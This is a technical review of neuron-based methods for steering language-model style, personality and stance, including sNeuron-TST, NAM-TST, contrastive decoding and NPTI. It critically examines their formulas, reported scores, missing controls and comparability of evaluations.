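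The evidence is much stronger for politeness than for formality. We can estimate how much of each change might be chance by treating the outputs with and without the intervention as independent samples, which is cautious because both runs rewrite the same sentences. The 14-point drop for impolite to polite is then about ten standard errors, and the two changes for polite to impolite are about four and five. None of the four formality changes reaches two standard errors. The 0.56-point rise for impolite to polite could also easily be chance, so most of the evidence that switching off source-style neurons helps with politeness comes from the polite-to-impolite direction.

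### How contrastive decoding chooses a word

To repair the loss of fluency, Lai and colleagues adapted *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a method for reducing factual errors in language models. Applying the unembedding matrix after any layer gives the word probabilities at that point, and DoLa favours words whose probability rises in the later layers. In one of the paper's examples, the right answer is "Olympia" and the tempting wrong answer is "Seattle". "Seattle" has a similar probability in every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability in the higher ones, so DoLa favours "Olympia".

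At each step, the method compares the final layer with one earlier layer. It chooses the earlier layer from a set of candidates, taking the one whose word probabilities differ most from the final ones. Each word then gets the score

score(w) = log [ p_final(w) / p_earlier(w) ]

and the softmax function turns the scores into new probabilities. Since softmax undoes the logarithm, each new probability is proportional to the ratio p_final / p_earlier. A word that doubles its probability between the two layers gets twice the weight of one that stays level.

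The ratio alone would be dangerous, because a nonsensical word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a ratio of 1,000. Chuang and colleagues therefore keep only words that pass a filter:

p_final(w) ≥ α × (highest final probability of any word), with α = 0.1

The filter also keeps the model from passing over obvious words. If "was" has a final probability of 95%, any other word would need at least 9.5% to pass, but all the other words together have only 5%. The model therefore writes "was" even though its probability has hardly changed since the middle layers.

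Chuang and colleagues divide a 32-layer model into a lower and an upper half and use validation data to choose which half supplies the candidate layers. For style, Lai and colleagues instead use the last four layers as candidates, because those contain the most style neurons. They reason that once the source-style neurons are off, words of the target style gain probability suddenly near the end of the model.

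Suppose the model has written "Neither dish was prepared with" and must choose between "quality" and "poor". With these made-up probabilities, both words pass the filter's 5% threshold.

| Word | Probability in the earlier layer | Probability in the final layer | Ratio | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quality" | 40% | 40% | 1 | 9% |
| "poor" | 5% | 50% | 10 | 91% |

Before the contrast, the two words are nearly level. Afterwards "poor" is ten times as likely as "quality", because it jumped late.

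The study's own illustration shows the opposite. Contrastive decoding makes "poor" less likely, and the model produces the fluent sentence "Neither dish was prepared with quality veggies". Lai and colleagues say the step takes fluency into account, but nothing in the formula measures fluency. The formula could produce their result if "poor" had already peaked before the final layer. For example, if "poor" fell from 60% to 50% while "quality" rose from 20% to 40%, "quality" would end up with 71%. But they describe target-style words as having low probability in early layers and jumping near the end, and the contrast makes such words more likely. The formula would also have to promote "Neither" over "Both" while suppressing "poor" in the same sentence, although in their account "Neither" and "poor" are both negative words whose probability rises late.

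The printed filter has a problem too, because it is missing the factor α. Without α, a word's final probability must be at least as high as the highest final probability of any word. Apart from ties, only the top word can meet this condition, so it would get a probability of 100% and the contrast would never change the choice. Lai and colleagues almost certainly used a looser filter in their experiments, because they report different results for different candidate layers, which would be impossible with the printed filter. They don't give a value for α, but they may have kept the original 0.1.

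### What the full method achieves

With both parts switched on, style accuracy was higher than the unmodified model's in all twelve directions.

| Direction | Test sentences | Unmodified Llama 3 | Full method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 500 | 80.00% | 80.80% | 0.80 |
| Formal to informal | 500 | 11.20% | 14.40% | 3.20 |
| Toxic to neutral | 2,000 | 47.67% | 55.36% | 7.69 |
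| Neutral to toxic | 2,000 | 29.04% | 31.98% | 2.94 |
| Democratic to Republican | 1,000 | 35.50% | 37.81% | 2.31 |
| Republican to Democratic | 1,000 | 48.20% | 50.30% | 2.10 |
| Impolite to polite | 2,000 | 79.50% | 80.63% | 1.13 |
| Polite to impolite | 2,000 | 14.80% | 23.27% | 8.47 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 500 | 63.80% | 73.40% | 9.60 |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 500 | 43.80% | 45.14% | 1.34 |
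| Positive to negative | 1,000 | 76.40% | 77.93% | 1.53 |
| Negative to positive | 1,000 | 52.80% | 54.73% | 1.93 |

The average gain is 3.6 points, but three directions account for most of it, and the median is 2.2. If each direction used the whole test set, the same rough calculation as before gives gains of more than three standard errors for toxic to neutral, polite to impolite and Shakespearean to modern. The gain for neutral to toxic is about two standard errors, and the other eight are smaller. All twelve changes are positive, which is somewhat reassuring because chance alone would rarely produce this. In most directions, though, a user would hardly notice the difference.

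The method also does not correct the large imbalance between directions. Llama 3 succeeds at making text formal or polite about 80% of the time and mostly fails at the reverse. Even with the full method, it fails to write informally in about six out of seven attempts. Lai and colleagues attribute the imbalance to training data dominated by polite, neutral and formal text, and to language models' tendency to give safe answers. In 2025, Kong and colleagues achieved higher scores with a method that shifts activations instead of setting them to zero.

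Perplexity fell below the unmodified model's in all twelve directions, most for Shakespearean to modern (from 197.62 to 151.71). Deactivation alone had raised perplexity wherever the researchers measured it, so the contrast more than reversed that increase. But the study's similarity measure for content preservation fell in nine directions, mostly by small amounts. The largest drop was from 89.14 to 82.47, for polite to impolite.

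### What each part contributes

For toxicity and authorship, Lai and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together.

| Setting | Toxic to neutral | Neutral to toxic | Shakespearean to modern | Modern to Shakespearean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama 3 | 47.67% | 29.04% | 63.80% | 43.80% |
| Deactivation only | 52.63% | 31.07% | 68.39% | 44.71% |
| Contrast only | 46.82% | 28.31% | 63.23% | 43.16% |
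| Both | 55.36% | 31.98% | 73.40% | 45.14% |

Contrastive decoding slightly lowered style accuracy by itself but raised it once the source-style neurons were off, by 5.0 points for Shakespearean to modern. Lai and colleagues explain that without deactivation, the last few layers differ too little from the final one for the contrast to have much effect. This explanation fits their formula better than it fits their illustration. If contrastive decoding worked by holding back target-style words, we would expect it to lower style accuracy, but it seems to amplify the jumps that deactivation causes in the last few layers. That leaves the improvement in fluency without a clear explanation.

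The choice of candidate layers affects accuracy considerably. When the researchers used early layers, which is how they describe the original method, accuracy was 1.6 to 7.5 points lower in all twelve directions. For toxic to neutral it was 49.25%, below the 52.63% for deactivation with no contrast. Chuang and colleagues also found the technique sensitive to the choice of layer. When they used a single fixed layer for maths problems, layer 10 worked best on one sample and layer 2 on another.

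Other decoding methods achieve some of the same gain. Nucleus sampling, a common method that draws each word at random from the most likely candidates, reached 72.79% for Shakespearean to modern, close to the 73.40% for contrastive decoding. For toxic to neutral, a method called contrastive search, which is unrelated despite its name, reached 54.05%, compared with 55.36% for contrastive decoding. Lai and colleagues discuss both as alternatives to use after deactivation. If the neurons were off in these runs, much of the gain from contrastive decoding in these two directions comes from replacing whichever decoder the deactivation-only runs used. Contrastive decoding still scored highest of the three in every direction, though never by more than two points.

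### Why removing shared neurons seemed to hurt in politics

Leaving out the neurons that both styles share helped in every direction except Democratic to Republican. The improvement from Republican to Democratic suggests that this exception has some explanation other than the shared neurons being useful for controlling political style.

The scores without removal come from the entropy rule of Tang and colleagues, which assigned nearly all the neurons it selected on political text to both parties. Switching off the "Democratic" neurons is therefore almost the same intervention as switching off the "Republican" ones, and should push the output the same way whatever the prompt asks for. Consistent with this, the share of outputs classed as Republican rose relative to the unmodified model both when the prompt asked for Republican text (from 35.5% to 40.9%) and when it asked for Democratic text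 (from 51.8% to 55.2%). The first rise counts as a success and the second as a failure. The second is small enough to be chance, but together the results give little reason to think that the shared neurons offer any useful control.

The eleven improvements are also weaker evidence for removing the overlap than they appear. In every direction, the score without removal is identical to that of the entropy-rule baseline, so the comparison is between two different selection rules. Testing the effect of removal alone would require keeping the new rule and skipping only the removal step.

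### The copying problem

With no neurons switched off, the model sometimes fails because it doesn't rewrite the sentence at all. When Lai and colleagues asked Llama 3 to make polite text impolite, 34% of its outputs were identical to the input. Even when it changes something, the model seems to follow the input more than the instruction. When asked to make formal sentences informal, the unmodified model produced outputs that counted as formal 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% when asked to make informal sentences formal.

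Copying the input can raise a system's scores on measures of meaning. *RT-SFT* (2026) included a baseline that returns every input unchanged and scored it with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a reference rewrite. This baseline got the highest BLEU score in one of the four style domains, although the classifier assigned only 10.7% of its outputs to the target style. Likewise, the unmodified Llama 3 had its best content-preservation score when rewriting polite text as impolite. Part of the drop from 89.14 to 82.47 under the full method is expected when a model stops copying, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the rewrites are bad.

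Lai and colleagues report that their method reduces copying when changing text from polite to impolite, formal to informal, and neutral to toxic. Contrastive decoding may help because it favors words whose probability rises in the later layers. Chuang and colleagues found that the model's predictions of words copied from the prompt tend to settle by the middle layers, so contrastive decoding doesn't favor those words.

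However, copying accounts for at most 40% of the unmodified model's failures from polite to impolite, a direction in which 85.2% of its outputs failed. In the other failures, the model changed the sentence but didn't make it impolite enough for the classifier. The three baselines with neuron rules borrowed from multilingual research also copied less than the unmodified model, but they had lower style accuracy in many directions.

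Switching off source-style neurons can also lose the meaning. The study gives three examples of the method's more varied wording, and all three change what the sentence says. To make "It's hot, open the window" polite, the unmodified model only adds "please". With the full method, the model writes "Do you mind if I open the window?", so the speaker offers to do it instead. In the informal sentence about exams, the full method drops the opening "i don't know", which the unmodified model keeps. A complaint about a dry slice with a weird taste becomes "The slice was moist and taste good", while the unmodified model copies the complaint. The last change is unavoidable when the task is to turn a negative review into a positive one, but the other two are mistakes. Kong and colleagues also object that deactivating neurons often loses part of the content.

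### Missing controls and unexplained differences

The study reports no random-neuron control in its main text or appendices, although such controls were already in use for language neurons. Tang and colleagues included random deactivation in their tests. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), which Lai and colleagues cite, compares language neurons with random ones drawn from particular groups of layers and from the whole model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) compares the 1,000 neurons it studies with 1,000 random ones from the same layers. Drawing from the same layers would be especially important for style neurons, because so many of them are near the end of the model, where any change directly affects word choice.

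The three baselines are a partial substitute because they choose neurons by different rules. For Shakespearean to modern, they lowered accuracy from 63.80% to between 53.74% and 55.80%, while deactivation with the new rule raised it to 68.39% even without the contrast, so the choice of neurons clearly matters. But the comparison favours the new rule, because the researchers tuned its list length over 20 values on validation data and kept the baselines at the settings published for languages. The baselines may also switch off a different number of neurons in different layers, so they can't show what switching off an equally large random set from the same layers would do.

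The study doesn't report repeated runs or error ranges, which matters because many of the gains are only one or two points. It is also unclear how the researchers calculated some scores. For example, an accuracy of 80.53% on 500 sentences would mean 402.65 correct outputs, so the figure may be an average over several runs or come from a test set of a different size. Some results that should agree also differ. In the comparison on removing shared neurons, the new rule scores 63.00% for Shakespearean to modern, slightly worse than the unmodified model. In the test of the method's separate parts, deactivation alone scores 68.39% and the full method scores 73.40%. If 63.00% is also a score for deactivation alone, two versions of the same experiment differ by 5.4 points, which is more than the full method gains in nine of its twelve directions.

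Kong and colleagues' follow-up work has not settled the matter, because they copied the published scores into their comparison instead of rerunning the experiment. Lai and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could repeat the experiment with several random sets of neurons. The politeness results would be the best place to start, because they show the largest difference between switching off one style's neurons and switching off the other's.

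## Does shifting style neurons work better than switching them off?

Shifting has better published scores than switching off. In July 2025, Kong and colleagues presented NAM-TST (neuron activation modulation for text style transfer), which moves style-related units towards the target style instead of setting them to zero, as sNeuron-TST does. They report higher style accuracy than sNeuron-TST in all eight rewriting directions that both studies cover. But they copied the sNeuron-TST scores from the earlier paper and used different classifiers for their own, so part of the improvement may come from the change of classifiers. The two methods also change different units in different layers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from shifting.

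Shifting a unit's activations should do less damage than setting them to zero. If the activations on three successive tokens are 1, 4 and 2, setting them to zero gives 0, 0 and 0, which erases any information in how they vary from token to token. Adding 3 gives 4, 7 and 5, which preserves the differences. A shift can also raise activations that are too low for the target style, while deactivation can only remove what is already there.

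### How far the activations move

Kong and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as Lai's group. Their selection by activation difference times gradient left 409 units. While the model generates text, the method uses each selected unit's target-minus-source difference, Δa(k) for unit k, to change its activation to

a(k) + λ × Δa(k)

With λ = 1, a unit at its source-style average would move to its target-style average. Kong and colleagues set λ to 5, which pushes units well past the target average, though they describe this as aligning the units with the target style. For example, if a unit averages 2.0 on modern English and 2.6 on Shakespeare, the rule adds 3.0, so a typical modern value becomes 5.0.

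The shift may be even larger, because the formula for Δa(k) sums activations over a whole sentence. For ten-token sentences, the difference in this example would be 6.0 instead of 0.6, and the rule would add 30 at every token. The paper doesn't mention dividing by sentence length. Without that step, the shift has the same sentence-length bias as the selection scores.

For modern to Shakespearean English, the researchers varied λ and found that accuracy rose with it, which is some evidence that the shift influences style. The score from BLEURT, a trained model that rates how closely two texts match in meaning, fell by only about 0.01. The researchers don't report whether they chose the value 5 on data separate from the test sentences. They also don't explain where the sentiment pairs came from, although the Yelp reviews come unpaired.

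### Units that carry both style and content

Kong and colleagues use the word "intertwined" for the style units that are also in their content set, roughly 100 of the 409. They argue that a model doesn't process style and content separately. Shifting such a unit at full strength might change what a sentence says, so they multiply its shift by a factor based on G(k), the unit's gradient when the model rewrites content:

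factor(k) = 1 / log₁₀(G(k) − G_min + ε)

G_min is the smallest gradient among the intertwined units, and ε is a constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The factor is meant to protect content, but its effect depends heavily on the size of the expression inside the logarithm.

| G(k) − G_min + ε | Factor | Effect on the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | Full strength, in the wrong direction |
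| 2 | 3.3 | More than tripled |
| 10 | 1 | Unchanged |
| 100 | 0.5 | Halved |
| 1,000,000 | 0.17 | Cut to a sixth |

The formula works as intended only when the expression is above 10. This may hold for most units, because each gradient is a sum over all of the model's weights. But the expression always equals ε for the unit with the smallest gradient, and if ε is tiny, that unit is shifted in the wrong direction. When the expression is large, the factor varies little between units. Raising the expression from 10,000 to 1,000,000 only lowers the factor from 0.25 to 0.17.

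Kong and colleagues tested the treatment of these units by running the authorship task with and without it. With it, accuracy rose from 69.2% to 72.6% for modern to Shakespeare and from 80.2% to 82.4% for Shakespeare to modern, while BLEURT fell by 0.001 in each direction. On 500 test sentences, the accuracy gains are 17 and 11 sentences. By the same rough calculation as for sNeuron-TST, the larger gain is about 1.2 standard errors, so both could be due to chance.

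According to the paper, the runs without the treatment left the intertwined units unchanged, so the experiment compares a scaled shift with no shift. At most, the result suggests that shifting these units slightly improves style without visibly harming meaning. Testing whether scaling protects content would also require a run that shifts them at full strength, which the paper does not report. In any case, the other 300 or so units produce most of the effect.

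### A steering vector with most entries set to zero

The 409 units are probably coordinates of the residual stream, since 409 is about a tenth of the stream's width of 4,096 in this model. Kong and colleagues also call a unit's value its "hidden state", which fits this reading. They don't state how many units they searched or link to any code, so this remains an inference. The units could instead belong to the output of a feed-forward block, which is also 4,096 numbers wide, but the model adds that output straight to the residual stream, so shifting them there would have the same effect.

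If so, NAM-TST is a form of activation steering. It keeps 409 of the steering vector's 4,096 entries, rescales about a quarter of those 409, and sets the rest to zero. Kong and colleagues criticise an earlier style-vector method for ignoring individual neurons, but they don't compare their results with it. They also don't report testing the full difference vector or 409 random units, so their experiments can't show whether the selection matters.

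They shift only the last layer's units, because they expect these to affect the output most. Only normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after that layer, so the shift changes a word's score by e·v, up to a scaling that is the same for all words. Here v is the vector of shifts and e is the word's unembedding vector. Since v doesn't depend on the sentence, each word gets the same bonus or penalty at every position.

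Suppose the shift raises the score of "thee" by 3 points relative to "you" and leaves other words unchanged. If we ignore the common scaling, "thee" becomes about 20 times as likely relative to "you". If the unmodified model gives "you" 90% and "thee" 5%, the shift raises "thee" to 51%, but if "thee" starts at 0.01%, it only reaches about 0.2%. The method can therefore make archaic words likely when they were already plausible, but no later layer can use the shift to reorganise the sentence. It can affect the rest of the text only through the words already generated.

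The published examples are consistent with this. The shifted model writes "thee" in a Shakespearean sentence, "kinda girly" in an informal one, and "dumb" in a toxic one. When asked to rewrite a complaint about a sandwich as a positive sentence, the unmodified model writes that the husband "got a reuben sandwich, but he didn't like it". The shifted model writes "My husband got a reuben sandwich, but he loved it", keeping a "but" that no longer makes sense. A few examples can't settle the matter, but a simple test would be to add a fixed list of word bonuses directly to the model's scores. If that worked equally well, there would be no need to describe the method in terms of neurons.

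### Higher scores, measured differently

The next table gives style accuracy in the eight directions.

| Direction | Unmodified Llama 3 | sNeuron-TST | NAM-TST | Gain over sNeuron-TST in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean to modern | 63.80% | 73.40% | 82.40% | 9.0 |
| Modern to Shakespearean | 43.80% | 45.14% | 72.60% | 27.5 |
| Positive to negative | 76.40% | 77.93% | 82.80% | 4.9 |
| Negative to positive | 52.80% | 54.73% | 70.00% | 15.3 |
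| Informal to formal | 80.00% | 80.80% | 92.60% | 11.8 |
| Formal to informal | 11.20% | 14.40% | 28.00% | 13.6 |
| Toxic to neutral | 47.67% | 55.36% | 70.42% | 15.1 |
| Neutral to toxic | 29.04% | 31.98% | 34.24% | 2.3 |

The average gain is 12.4 points, and most of the gains are too large to be sampling noise. But the first two columns come from Lai and colleagues, who used publicly available classifiers, while Kong and colleagues trained their own on the relevant datasets. A classifier trained on the same kind of text that supplied the activation differences may rely on the same words that the shift promotes. The test sentences also differ. For sentiment, Lai and colleagues used 1,000 sentences per direction, while Kong and colleagues used 500 from a cleaned version of the dataset. They also used cleaned test sets for authorship and formality.

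The BLEURT scores suggest that the two set-ups are not comparable. NAM-TST scores higher than sNeuron-TST in all eight directions, and sometimes much higher, as with 0.678 against 0.073 for informal to formal. The copied score for the unmodified Llama 3 in that direction is 0.089, but Kong and colleagues measured 0.636 for Qwen-2.5-7B, another unmodified model of similar size. Llama 3 is unlikely to be that much worse at preserving a sentence's meaning.

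The experiment with λ supports the same conclusion. BLEURT fell by only about 0.01 as λ rose, and NAM-TST's score for modern to Shakespeare is 0.464. If the smallest λ was close to zero, the unmodified Llama 3 would have scored about 0.47 in this set-up, not the copied 0.320. The apparent advantage in content preservation may therefore come mostly or entirely from a difference in measurement. The accuracy figures could have the same problem. On Qwen, where the researchers scored both versions themselves, the average gain in accuracy over the unmodified model was less than 6 points.

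Perplexity is lower than for sNeuron-TST in five directions and higher in three. The largest increase is for modern to Shakespeare, from 134.86 to 189.64. Some increase is expected there, because perplexity is computed with GPT-2, which assigns low probability to archaic English even when it is well written.

Kong and colleagues also compare their method, NAM-TST, with prompt-based and supervised systems on changing positive reviews to negative. They score each system by multiplying accuracy by content preservation, dividing by perplexity and taking the cube root. NAM-TST comes first with 3.6, ahead of 3.4 for the best prompt-based system. Its score is based on a perplexity of 73, but their main results give 159.64 for the same direction, with what appears to be the same accuracy. With 159.64, NAM-TST would score about 2.8 and drop to fifth place.

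### Is the transfer less one-sided?

Llama 3 is much better at making text formal than informal, and Kong and colleagues present NAM-TST as a way to correct this imbalance. They plot the accuracy gap between the two directions of each task and conclude that the gap is smallest with NAM-TST. The accuracies they report support this conclusion for only two of the four tasks.

| Task | Gap, unmodified Llama 3 | Gap, sNeuron-TST | Gap, NAM-TST |
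|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | 20.0 points | 28.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Sentiment | 23.6 points | 23.2 points | 12.8 points |
| Formality | 68.8 points | 66.4 points | 64.6 points |
| Toxicity | 18.6 points | 23.4 points | 36.2 points |

NAM-TST narrows the gap a great deal for authorship and sentiment but barely changes it for formality, where two of the baselines from multilingual research have slightly smaller gaps of 61.8 and 63.6 points. It widens the gap for toxicity, where its gap is the largest of the six systems compared. Its average gap over the four tasks is 30.8 points, against 32.8 for the unmodified model.

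The gap between directions can grow even when both improve. In the toxicity task, accuracy rose in both directions, but much more in the already easier one. For formality, success in the hard direction nearly doubled, from 14.4% to 28.0%, while the easy direction gained almost as many points. NAM-TST therefore seems to improve transfer in general more than it corrects the imbalance. The modern-to-Shakespeare direction accounts for nearly half of its total gain over sNeuron-TST in the four harder directions.

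Even these comparisons are uncertain because the classifiers differ. A classifier that tends to label doubtful sentences "formal" raises measured accuracy when the target style is formal and lowers it when the target is informal. A more balanced classifier would shrink the gap between the two directions even if the generated text stayed the same.

### Later studies that shift neurons

No one seems to have published a rerun of either method on style transfer. Later work mostly applies related interventions to other tasks. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) extends activation steering to literary prose by examining which specific neurons matter. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) still adds to a neuron's activation, but the amount added is a multiple of the neuron's average activation on target text. If a neuron averages 4 on both target and non-target text, the rule of Kong and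 colleagues leaves it unchanged, while this one raises it. The newer rule therefore depends more on selecting the right neurons.

Comparing shifting with switching off requires applying both to the same neurons. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to this test, although it concerns recognising emotions in speech, not rewriting text. The researchers both deactivated and amplified the same neurons in three models. With the two better selection rules, amplification raised accuracy on the target emotion by about 2 to 3 points and left other emotions largely unchanged on average. Amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. Stronger amplification increased the gain but began to affect other emotions. The two interventions had complementary effects, which supports a causal role for the neurons but doesn't show which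 intervention would control writing better.

The more careful test of a shift in generated text changes a single neuron. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make a fictional texting partner more guarded or more eager. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-4B on both. They then ranked its roughly 295,000 feed-forward neurons by the average difference in activation, multiplied by the length of the neuron's output vector to reflect how strongly the neuron pushes the residual stream. They also set the strength of the intervention relative to the residual stream, so a dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical residual stream vector in that layer, whichever neuron they use. This allows a fair comparison with random neurons, which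 the raw shifts in NAM-TST would not.

Three language models rated the replies for interpersonal distance from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition produced them. Their average ratings were 1.08 to 1.17 for the unmodified model and 2.58 to 2.96 with the chosen neuron at a dose of 0.3. Three random neurons from the same layer gave averages between 1.17 and 2.00. The effect mostly increased with the dose up to 0.4, but at 0.5 the replies became vaguer instead of colder. When the researchers switched the direction of the shift during conversations, the replies changed as intended in 18 to 21 of 24 switches, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron.

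This is good evidence that shifting one neuron can change a manner of writing, but it has several limits. The single-message test had only 27 replies per condition, to nine prompts. Chawla and Dhiman chose the neuron and doses over several exploratory rounds, though they used fresh prompts for the final test. In a blind human comparison, the recorded reviewer judged many pairs about the same. Shifting the neuron towards warmth barely changed how distant the replies were, perhaps because the character was already so eager. The guarded stance also affected content, as the character sometimes refused to say what 9 times 6 is.

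A published neuron may not work elsewhere. Chawla and Dhiman first tried four single-neuron recipes from an online catalogue, and none produced the intended style at the dose tested. The "Partner" neuron added words such as "partner" to the replies, and the "Sleepy" neuron made the character talk about sleep.

Someone who only wants to rewrite a sentence may not need to change neuron activations. On the detoxification dataset that both style-transfer studies used, *RT-SFT* reports 79.2% style accuracy for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contains five worked examples, and 91.2% to 93.5% after fine-tuning with its best-performing kind of prompt. NAM-TST reached 70.42% from toxic to neutral. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differ, but it shows why neuron methods should be compared with a well-prompted model as well as an unmodified one.

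## Can neurons control personality, emotion or toxicity in free writing?

Researchers have altered neurons to make a model's open-ended answers sound more anxious, more agreeable or less toxic. These interventions can change the tone, length and even the advice in such an answer, whereas in sentence rewriting the original sentence determines most of the words. The evidence for emotion is weaker, because the main study tested which emotion a model recognises in a sentence rather than how it writes.

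### Finding neurons for each end of a personality trait

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each has a high and a low end, such as extraverted and introverted. In October 2024, Deng, Tang and colleagues published *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, which describes a method called NPTI for moving a model towards either end of a trait.

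To find the neurons, the researchers needed text in which a model acts out each end of a trait, so they built PersonalityBench, a set of 180,000 open-ended questions (36,000 per trait). GPT-4o wrote the questions by combining behaviours from a standard personality questionnaire with topics such as technology or the arts to create situations that involve a dilemma. The researchers used a separate set of about 90 questions per trait for testing. Five students checked 400 questions, and a majority of them accepted at least 90% for every trait.

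The model answers the questions with a description of a person at the high end of the trait in its prompt, and again with a description of the low end. For each neuron, Deng and colleagues measure the share of generated tokens on which its gate is above zero, and take the difference:

δ = p(high end) − p(low end)

A neuron with δ above 0.10 belongs to the high end, and one with δ below −0.10 belongs to the low end. Unlike the entropy rule for language neurons, this rule can assign a neuron to one end even if it fires often at both.

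The only planned difference between the two runs is the description in the prompt, so the rule finds neurons whose behaviour changes with that description. NPTI is then meant to recreate the description's effect without putting the description in the prompt.

### Raising one group and silencing the other

To make answers more extraverted, the method changes the activation n of each selected neuron as follows:

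high-end neurons: n + γ × a₉₅ × f(δ)

low-end neurons: min(0, n)

f(δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (|δ| − 0.15)))

Here a₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the neuron's normal activations, and γ is the overall strength, set to 1.4 for Llama 3 8B. The weight f(δ) is larger for neurons that distinguish the two ends of the trait more sharply. Neurons outside the two groups keep their values. To make answers more introverted, the method swaps the roles of the two groups.

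| Difference in firing rate | Weight f(δ) | Amount added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.38 | 0.53 × a₉₅ |
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.70 × a₉₅ |
| 30 points | 0.82 | 1.14 × a₉₅ |
| 50 points | 0.97 | 1.36 × a₉₅ |

Deng and colleagues say that a₉₅ keeps the change within each neuron's upper bounds. But with γ = 1.4, the added amount alone exceeds a₉₅ once the firing rates differ by more than about 24 points, so the strongest trait neurons go well beyond their usual range. The weighting still seems useful, because removing it barely changed trait scores but lowered fluency for most traits.

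In gated models such as Llama, the formula changes only the gate, so it amplifies whatever the second number contributes. Because the sign of that number can change from token to token, NPTI doesn't push the residual stream in one fixed direction the way a steering vector does.

### Scores against prompting and fine-tuning

ChatGPT rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how strongly it showed the intended end of the trait, and from 1 to 5 for fluency. Deng and colleagues add the average trait ratings for the two ends, so the maximum is 10. An unmodified model scores about 6. *DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 5.96 and 6.04 on every trait for an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B on the same benchmark. We would expect this if the rating for one end is the reverse of the rating for the other, so that a 4 for extraversion becomes a 2 for introversion.

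The table gives the averages over the five traits for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Trait score | Variance of trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adjective in the prompt | 8.39 | 0.96 | 9.94 |
| Detailed description in the prompt | 9.43 | 0.83 | 9.92 |
| Steering attention heads | 6.93 | 1.71 | 9.94 |
| Activation steering in one layer | 8.20 | 2.10 | 8.87 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 0.49 | 9.86 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 0.49 | 9.84 |

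NPTI ties with the detailed description on average, and its answers are more consistent. It does best on neuroticism, scoring 9.92 against 9.54 for the detailed description, and worst on openness, scoring 8.50 against 9.21. Five human judges ranked the answers to 200 questions by how well they expressed the trait. The average ranks were almost equal, at 2.27 for NPTI, 2.32 for the detailed description and 2.37 for fine-tuning. The human ranking matters because OpenAI's models wrote the test material and scored the answers.

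Deng and colleagues report no control experiment with random neurons, but damage to the model alone could hardly explain these scores. A total of 9.86 for extraversion means that the answers scored close to the maximum of 5 for both outgoing and reserved behavior, which damage would rarely produce.

The fluency result depends partly on the choice of γ. Larger values strengthened the trait but made the text less fluent, so the researchers chose the value with the highest trait score among those that kept the text as fluent as prompting did. They also adjusted γ for each new model. NPTI beat both kinds of prompt on all five traits with Qwen2.5-7B, three with Mistral 7B and two with Gemma 2 9B.

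Personality also affects the model's decisions as well as its style. One test question is whether to cancel a family trip for a new adventure. When prompted to be open and unconscientious, the model keeps the trip. When NPTI raises the activation of the neurons for the same two traits, the model cancels it, which arguably fits the requested character better.

Lai and colleagues claim that the last layers are mainly responsible for style, and most personality neurons were also in the deeper layers. Yet when Deng and colleagues altered one layer or five neighbouring layers at a time, the middle layers had the largest effect on agreeableness and neuroticism. The number of selected neurons in a layer is therefore a poor guide to its effect.

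### What later work on personality neurons found

The main dispute is about side effects. Deng and colleagues tested the altered Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The unmodified model solved 77.9%, and the ten interventions (two per trait) changed that score by +0.3 to −4.1 points. The largest loss on any of their tests was 7 points, on commonsense questions with the neuroticism neurons raised. The model's explanations in that test included expressions of anxiety and low confidence.

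Zheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test in 2026 with the same model and γ = 1.4, and found a much larger drop in accuracy. From 75.4%, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points when they pushed the model towards the high end of a trait and 41 points when they pushed it towards the low end. The model solved only about 9% of the problems when pushed towards low openness. They attribute the drop to the number of neurons that NPTI changes, but this can't explain why the original researchers found so little damage with the same method. Differences in prompts or in how the two groups extracted the final answers might explain it. We can't treat NPTI's effect on reasoning as small until someone compares the two set-ups directly.

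Zheng and colleagues count about 21,000 neurons for the high end of an average trait and 22,000 for the low end. Every intervention raises the activity of one group and silences the other, so it changes about 43,000 neurons, or 9% of the hidden units in Llama 3 8B.

Their alternative, DPN-LE, changes about 1,400 neurons. From 1,000 pairs of answers, it computes each neuron's average difference in activation between the two ends of a trait. It keeps neurons whose difference is large both in absolute terms (the top 0.5%) and relative to the neuron's normal variation (at least 0.8 standard deviations). During generation, it adds a multiple of that difference to each neuron's activation. DPN-LE scored 9.11 for the trait and 9.08 for fluency, slightly below the figures that Zheng and colleagues copied from the NPTI paper.

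DPN-LE did less harm than NPTI on GSM8K, with average losses of 10 points when steering toward the high end of a trait and 5 points toward the low end. But the researchers measured these losses at a strength of 0.8, where the trait score in their tests was only 8.02. That is about half of the possible increase from the starting score of 6 to the maximum, while NPTI achieves 86%. Some of DPN-LE's advantage may therefore come from weaker steering.

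One of their figures also raises doubts about whether there is a small set of personality neurons. In layer 12 of Llama 3, 40.5% of neurons differed between high and low openness by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and 24.4% did so for conscientiousness. Personality seems to change activity across much of the layer, and the number of neurons that count as special depends on the cutoff. The selection may also depend on the questions. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) uses PersonalityBench to compare how persona neurons are spread across layers for different topics.

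### Steering a label is not the same as steering text

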